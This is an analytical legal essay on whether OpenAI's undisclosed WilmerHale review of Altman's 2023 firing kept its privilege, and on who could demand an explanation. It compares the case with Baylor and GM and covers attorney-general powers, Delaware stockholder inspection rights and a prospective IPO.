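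Pepper Hamilton presented its Baylor findings in person, with slides, according to *Doe 1 et al v. Baylor University*, from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas. The women's lawyers still found references to a "report" in emails and billing records, and the firm had to explain that these concerned internal work product, according to ABA Journal's *Judge sanctions BigLaw firm for missing deadline*. WilmerHale may likewise hold notes, slides or drafts, even if it never wrote a final report.

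General Motors lost far less even though it published far more. In 2014 it hired the law firm Jenner & Block to find out why it had taken so long to recall cars with a faulty ignition switch. The lawyers interviewed 230 witnesses in seventy days, then produced a 315-page report. GM gave it to Congress, the Justice Department and the federal road-safety regulator, which put it online with personal details removed.

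People suing GM also wanted the interview notes, but Furman (2015) refused to order their release in *In re General Motors LLC Ignition Switch Litigation*. The notes were privileged under *Upjohn* and were work product, and Rule 502(a) limited the waiver because GM had disclosed the report to federal bodies and in a federal case. GM had not used the report to gain an advantage in court or presented it misleadingly. It had also agreed to hand over every company document the report cited, including privileged ones.

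The two cases differed because GM took the federal route and was willing to give opponents the whole report with much of the evidence. Both judges cared about fairness, and Baylor had been more selective about what it released. Length did not explain the difference. Pitman cited an older New York ruling in which the investment bank Kidder Peabody lost its privilege because of an 85-page report.

OpenAI's summary discloses less than Baylor's findings but more than a bare statement that a company has consulted its lawyers, which normally doesn't waive privilege. It attributes specific conclusions to WilmerHale, much as Baylor's findings did to Pepper Hamilton, but it is far shorter and quotes no evidence, so readers couldn't check the conclusions. A judge could have gone either way on whether the summary waived privilege, so the committee accepted some legal risk by publishing it.

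### The order of 25 March 2026

Musk's lawsuit did not settle the waiver question. In July 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give Musk documents about the firing, finding them relevant to his charitable-trust and fraud claims (Eslinger, 2025, *OpenAI Must Give Musk Info On Altman Firing In Fraud Suit*). Before the trial, Musk asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers to keep the WilmerHale investigation from the jury, arguing that the evidence was prejudicial, contained hearsay and involved "selective privilege disclosures". By the last objection he presumably meant that OpenAI had revealed the conclusions it liked and withheld the rest.

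*Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gave him most of what he wanted. Witnesses could tell the jury that OpenAI had consulted lawyers about the firing, but not that a prominent law firm had conducted an independent investigation on which OpenAI relied, because that would have required a "mini-trial" on the investigation. The judge also saw no basis for admitting the press release about the results or the accompanying resolutions.

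This was a ruling on evidence, and the judge did not decide whether OpenAI had waived privilege. The ruling may even have helped OpenAI keep WilmerHale's work private, because it stopped the company from relying on the investigation in court. When a company does that, its opponent can demand the material behind the investigation, as Baylor discovered. McGuireWoods describes a 2023 case from the same federal district in which a company lost protection for factual work product in this way.

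No such restriction applied outside court, where Taylor had already used the review's findings to answer Toner. Neither Toner nor the public could check what those findings were based on.

### Protecting the people who talked

Privilege belongs to the company, as Jenner & Block's lawyers told GM employees at the start of each interview. A company can waive its privilege without asking the people it interviewed, so a witness who wants anonymity needs a separate promise of confidentiality.

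Baylor did raise this concern, saying that many students with no connection to the lawsuit wanted to remain anonymous (The Texas Tribune, 2017). OpenAI's announcement contains no similar argument. A contributor to *An OA update*, an online forum thread, had heard that the investigators were not offering confidentiality. This is weak, second-hand evidence, but if it is true, OpenAI had no promise to keep. Some witnesses could still have feared for their careers.

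Redaction would have done only a little to protect witnesses such as Murati and Sutskever, because OpenAI had only a handful of senior executives and colleagues would have recognised them from the description of a meeting. A careful author could have built the report around emails and Altman's own statements, leaving out who had complained. Murati and Sutskever have since testified, so protecting them no longer justifies much secrecy, though other witnesses may still have a claim to confidentiality.

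### What the committee could have done instead

Farrow contrasted OpenAI with Enron and WorldCom, where he said WilmerHale's investigations had led to hundreds of published pages. The comparison is a bit unfair because OpenAI was under much less pressure to publish. Enron and WorldCom had collapsed in accounting scandals, and GM was facing a criminal investigation when it released its report. A less extreme precedent is the civil-rights audit of Starbucks that the law firm Covington & Burling published after accusations of racial bias. Bloomberg Law mentioned that audit when WilmerHale began investigating OpenAI.

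A full public report would have let outsiders judge the evidence about Altman, but OpenAI would have lost privilege in the report and, if a judge followed the Baylor ruling, in much of the material behind it. Redacting names would have helped protect witnesses without restoring privilege in the rest of the text. A more detailed summary would have been more useful than the one OpenAI released, but closer to the one that led to Baylor's loss of privilege.

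Oral briefings give opponents in litigation the fewest documents to request, but they also leave later directors dependent on what Taylor and Summers remember and choose to pass on. A confidential written report for the board would have avoided this without waiving privilege, because the directors act for the client. Altman rejoined the board on the day of the announcement, so the committee would have had to stop him from reading what his colleagues had said about him. Although this is awkward, boards can restrict a document to directors without a personal interest in it. Privilege does not justify leaving the other independent directors without a written report, though it is a decent argument for keeping one from the public.

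The committee could also have told the public more without publishing any of WilmerHale's work. Privilege does not cover facts, so the directors could have used board minutes and company emails to write a short chronology of what Altman had told the old board and when. Baylor's argument that it had released only facts failed because it had attributed them to its lawyers. A chronology that left WilmerHale out would have been much easier to defend, though OpenAI would still have had to decide how much embarrassment it was willing to accept.

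## Deciding who is owed an explanation when a charity controls the company

The attorneys general of California and Delaware had the strongest legal right to find out why OpenAI's board fired Altman, though they had no financial stake in the company. The investors and employees who pushed for his return had much weaker rights, and the public had hardly any.

### What each group could demand in 2023 and 2024

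California's attorney general can investigate whether any charity that does business in the state is carrying out its purposes. The office can summon directors and officers, question them under oath and make them produce documents without first filing a lawsuit. Delaware's attorney general can also issue subpoenas and sue a charity's directors. Either official could have asked the old board for its evidence about Altman, though not normally for privileged legal advice. Neither state required a charity to report that it had dismissed its chief executive or why, so unless one of the officials asked, any explanation to them from the directors would have been voluntary.

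The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, can also examine a charity's books and summon witnesses, but only to settle tax questions, such as whether insiders have taken the charity's money for themselves. An examiner might have looked into Altman's ownership of the OpenAI Startup Fund, but not into whether he had warned the board about ChatGPT's launch, which is not a tax matter. The IRS must also keep its examinations confidential, so the public would not have learned what one found.

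The public does get Form 990, the annual return that a charity must show to anyone who asks. It lists the directors and the top officers' pay, and the charity must state whether it has a conflict-of-interest policy and whether it has discovered a significant diversion of its assets. The form has no question about why a chief executive left.

OpenAI had promised more than this. From its founding, its tax returns stated that any member of the public could review its governing documents, financial statements and conflict-of-interest rules. The public probably can't enforce a practice that a charity describes on a tax form, and OpenAI later dropped the policy, which a reporter discovered when requesting the documents after the firing. The original bylaws stayed public because OpenAI had filed them in 2016 with its application for tax exemption. They showed how a few directors could remove Altman,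 but not whether the board had since changed the rules. The withheld documents would not have revealed why the board fired him, but the conflict-of-interest rules would have helped outsiders judge Toner's complaint about the Startup Fund.

Donors also had little right to an explanation. Someone who gives to a charity gives up control of the money and has little right to question the directors later unless the terms of the gift provide for it. Charities often keep large donors informed anyway because they hope for another gift. Musk had donated to OpenAI, but he got documents about the firing through litigation.

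Investors relied mainly on their contracts. Blank Rome's *Delaware 'Books and Records' Law Is Keeping up with Tech* explains that members of a Delaware limited liability company (LLC) have an inspection right similar to a stockholder's. The company's operating agreement can restrict that right. The right also covers only the company they invested in, and the directors who fired Altman sat on the board of the charity that controlled it.

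The investors learned very little. Farrow told The Verge that Microsoft's Satya Nadella could not find anyone to explain what had happened, and that the directors mostly stopped taking calls. Some of the investors who campaigned for Altman's return now say they would have worried more if they had known the allegations in full. They have the benefit of hindsight, but their comments suggest that a few confidential conversations with large investors might have helped the board more than a longer press release.

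Employees had no legal right to know why Altman had been fired. Their claim to an explanation rested on the directors' need to keep them, and on whatever they thought the Charter entitled them to. It is less clear what they wanted to hear. In May 2025 OpenAI's lawyers told California's attorney general there was "zero support" for the claim that staff had backed Altman for financial reasons, according to a letter that the journalist Garrison Lovely obtained and reported on in *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*. A former employee who had signed the staff letter supporting Altman told Lovely this was a lie, because people had "millions of dollars on the line" in the pending share sale. The former employee also said many colleagues did not really trust Altman but thought the company would not survive if they did not sign. If this one anonymous account is right, evidence against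 Altman would have mattered less to those employees than a credible plan for OpenAI to survive without him.

### Why OpenAI might owe more than other charities

No stockholders could vote OpenAI's directors out for keeping quiet. The directors had named humanity as their beneficiary, and OpenAI's founders had said that its technology could lead to human extinction. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes Altman saying in 2020 that a company that built artificial general intelligence might capture all the future value in the universe, which was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have".

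The board's power to fire the chief executive was one of the main safeguards OpenAI offered against those dangers. When the directors used it, investors and staff forced them to back down. People who were relying on the safeguard needed to know whether the directors had misused it or had been right to fire Altman, in which case the safeguard had failed. Neither the old board nor the new one gave them enough information to tell.

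Delaware precedent offers this argument some support. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), which Not For Private Gain (2025) cites, the state's Supreme Court held that those who control a charitable foundation have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". But the court was describing how they must run the charity, not what they must tell people about it. A lawyer could argue that a charity devoted to safe AI advances its goals by being open about its own failures, but this would be a new legal argument.

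Defenders of the board's silence can answer that charity law has never worked this way. Directors owe their duties to the charity itself, and every charity exists to benefit the public in some sense, so naming humanity as the beneficiary does not entitle any particular person to information. A general duty to explain dismissals would also cover a great many organizations. *Profit or Purpose*, a Capitalisn't podcast interview with Chan Loui, puts nonprofits at roughly 4 percent of the American economy, including most universities and hospitals. That breadth is a good reason not to impose the duty on all charities, but a weaker objection to expecting more from one whose founders thought its product might threaten everyone.

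The attorney general already represents the public, and directors can tell that official in private what they cannot safely publish. In November 2023, doing so would have protected Murati and put the board's reasons on record with someone who could act on them. However, Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz doubted that regulators had the money to intervene effectively. Handing over WilmerHale's findings later would also have put privilege at risk, but the directors could still have told the attorney general the facts.

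Publicity could also have harmed the mission, since a public fight over Altman's honesty might have driven away the researchers and capital that OpenAI needed. This argument for silence is more persuasive for March 2024, when the company was stable again and publishing the evidence could have restarted the crisis, than for November 2023. By the time most of the staff had threatened to leave that November, the directors had little left to protect by keeping quiet.

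### What the 2025 restructuring changed

In October 2025 OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The charity received stock that Not For Private Gain (2026) values at close to $200 billion, and it kept the sole power to appoint the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change after securing 20 concessions. On safety and security, for example, the directors may consider only the mission, not the stockholders' profits. The company must also publish an annual report on its progress towards the mission.

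The attorneys general had a good opportunity to demand a public account of the firing during the negotiations, because OpenAI badly wanted their consent. But the concessions that Not For Private Gain describes concern OpenAI's future conduct. Even the campaign, which has asked OpenAI for many things, left the firing out of the eight topics it listed for the first annual report. Those topics included how the charity's safety committee had used its powers, how directors managed their divided loyalties and whether a stock-market listing would weaken the charity's control.

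The directors' loyalties are divided because almost everyone on the charity's board also sits on the company's. In September 2026 the only exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, although the agreements required a second director who sits only on the charity's board within a year of the restructuring. If the directors dismissed a chief executive now, many of them would have to answer to an attorney general as directors of the charity and to stockholders as directors of the company.

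Critics saw the arrival of stockholders as a loss. Tyler Whitmer of Not For Private Gain told Lovely that the plan shifted enforcement of the mission from public servants to "self interested shareholders". Lovely also reported that no Delaware public benefit corporation had ever been held liable for neglecting its mission. However, stockholders are useful for getting information because, unlike the public, they have a right to inspect company documents.

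### What a stockholder could obtain

Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets stockholders inspect a company's documents for a proper purpose, such as valuing their shares or investigating possible wrongdoing. The stockholder sends a written demand under oath. If the company refuses, or does not reply within five business days, the stockholder can ask Delaware's Court of Chancery to order an inspection.

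OpenAI's stockholders can already use section 220 to complain about the unwritten WilmerHale review and demand the documents behind it, unless they have signed that right away, as investors in private companies sometimes do. Farrow argued that stockholders could do this if OpenAI lists its shares. The right does not depend on a listing, but a listing would let anyone buy shares, including pension funds and others with experience of making such demands.

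Such a stockholder would have little trouble showing a credible basis to infer possible wrongdoing, as the test requires. *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (Holmes, Crough and colleagues, 2025) describes recent cases that keep this test easy to meet. A trust with Amazon shares met it by citing unfinished lawsuits and investigations. In a case against Paramount, a judge accepted news articles based on anonymous sources. Akin's *Delaware Supreme Court Signals Flexibility in Section 220 Actions* (2026) reports that the state's Supreme Court, split three to two, has since allowed some flexibility in high-profile disputes where facts keep emerging after the demand. The New Yorker's investigation of Altman would probably count as evidence.

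The records the stockholder would get are much harder to predict. Before 2025, Delaware courts could order companies to produce emails and text messages if a stockholder needed them, a particular risk for companies that did business informally. The legislature narrowed the right in March 2025. Courts now start from nine kinds of formal record, listed in the copy of the statute on Counsel Stack, a legal database. The list includes minutes of board and committee meetings, records of board decisions, and materials directors received in connection with a decision, but not emails. The bill's text, published by Vote Smart (2025), exempts demands made on or before 17 February 2025 but not later demands about earlier events.

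Suppose a pension fund buys OpenAI shares in 2027 and asks for all records on the WilmerHale review. The fund would own stock in the company, but the special committee that heard the briefings belonged to the charity. Section 220 covers the records of the stockholder's company and, within limits, those of its subsidiaries. It does not mention a parent's records. The company may have copies of some of the charity's papers, but these would not be minutes of the company's own board, so the fund would probably have to meet the harder test for documents outside the nine categories.

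Even if the fund got past this problem, it might obtain few documents. It could ask for the committee's minutes, the resolutions that accompanied the announcement and any slides the directors had seen. If there were no minutes, the court could order their "functional equivalent", perhaps an email recording what the committee had decided. But this power covers only certain missing records, such as minutes, records of board decisions and annual accounts. It does not cover materials for the board, so the court could not order a substitute for a report that nobody wrote. And if the minutes recorded only that lawyers had presented their findings, OpenAI could argue that the court could not order a substitute because minutes existed.

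For anything else, such as the directors' emails or WilmerHale's interview notes, the fund would have to show a compelling need and provide clear and convincing evidence that the specific records were necessary and essential to its purpose. That is difficult for someone who does not know what records exist. At least one stockholder has succeeded. In *Robert F. Moran v. UNation, Inc*, the magistrate Wright (2025) awarded nearly all the records sought by the former chief executive of an events company, who was also its largest outside stockholder. But Wright took the former executive's allegations as true because the company had not defended the case, whereas OpenAI probably would.

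Privilege would be another obstacle. Delaware courts can set it aside for stockholders who show good cause, but rarely do. The company could also redact passages unrelated to the fund's purpose. According to a law-firm guide on Mondaq, the two sides typically sign a confidentiality agreement. Anything the fund obtained might therefore stay private unless it led to a lawsuit.

Farrow's warning is stronger if the fund asks what the company's own directors knew. The statutory list includes any materials the directors receive for a decision about Altman, such as setting his pay. If those materials contain nothing about the review, the fund could argue that the directors had not properly informed themselves about him. A missing report would then embarrass OpenAI, although the fund still would not learn what WilmerHale had found.

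Minutes are not always reliable either. Farrow described a director who apparently wanted to vote against OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit but was recorded as abstaining, after a lawyer warned that a vote against could attract too much scrutiny. OpenAI disputes this.

Directors have a much stronger right than stockholders. Under section 220 they can examine all of a corporation's records for a purpose related to their job, and to stop them the corporation has to prove that the purpose is improper. Delaware generally applies its corporate rules to nonprofit directors too, so someone who joined the charity's board after the review could probably insist on seeing whatever notes, emails and slides exist. A director can also ask the people who were in the room to repeat what was only said aloud.

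### What a listing would add

OpenAI submitted draft listing papers to the SEC in June 2026 (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). Greg Brockman said in November that the company expected to be ready to list in 2027 (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026). The latest target is the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026). Because the draft is confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether it mentions the firing. SEC rules require a company to publish its papers at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors.

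Once listed, OpenAI would have to report a chief executive's departure, but still not the reason for it. Its prospectus, the document that describes a company to buyers of its shares, could reveal more about 2023. It must cover each senior executive's last five years of work, which for a listing in 2027 would include the week Altman lost his job. OpenAI could describe that week in a sentence or two without publishing WilmerHale's findings. But a company is liable for a prospectus that misleads investors, including by leaving out important facts. If the prospectus said that an independent review had supported Altman, investors could later sue over whether that description was fair and ask a court for the evidence behind it.
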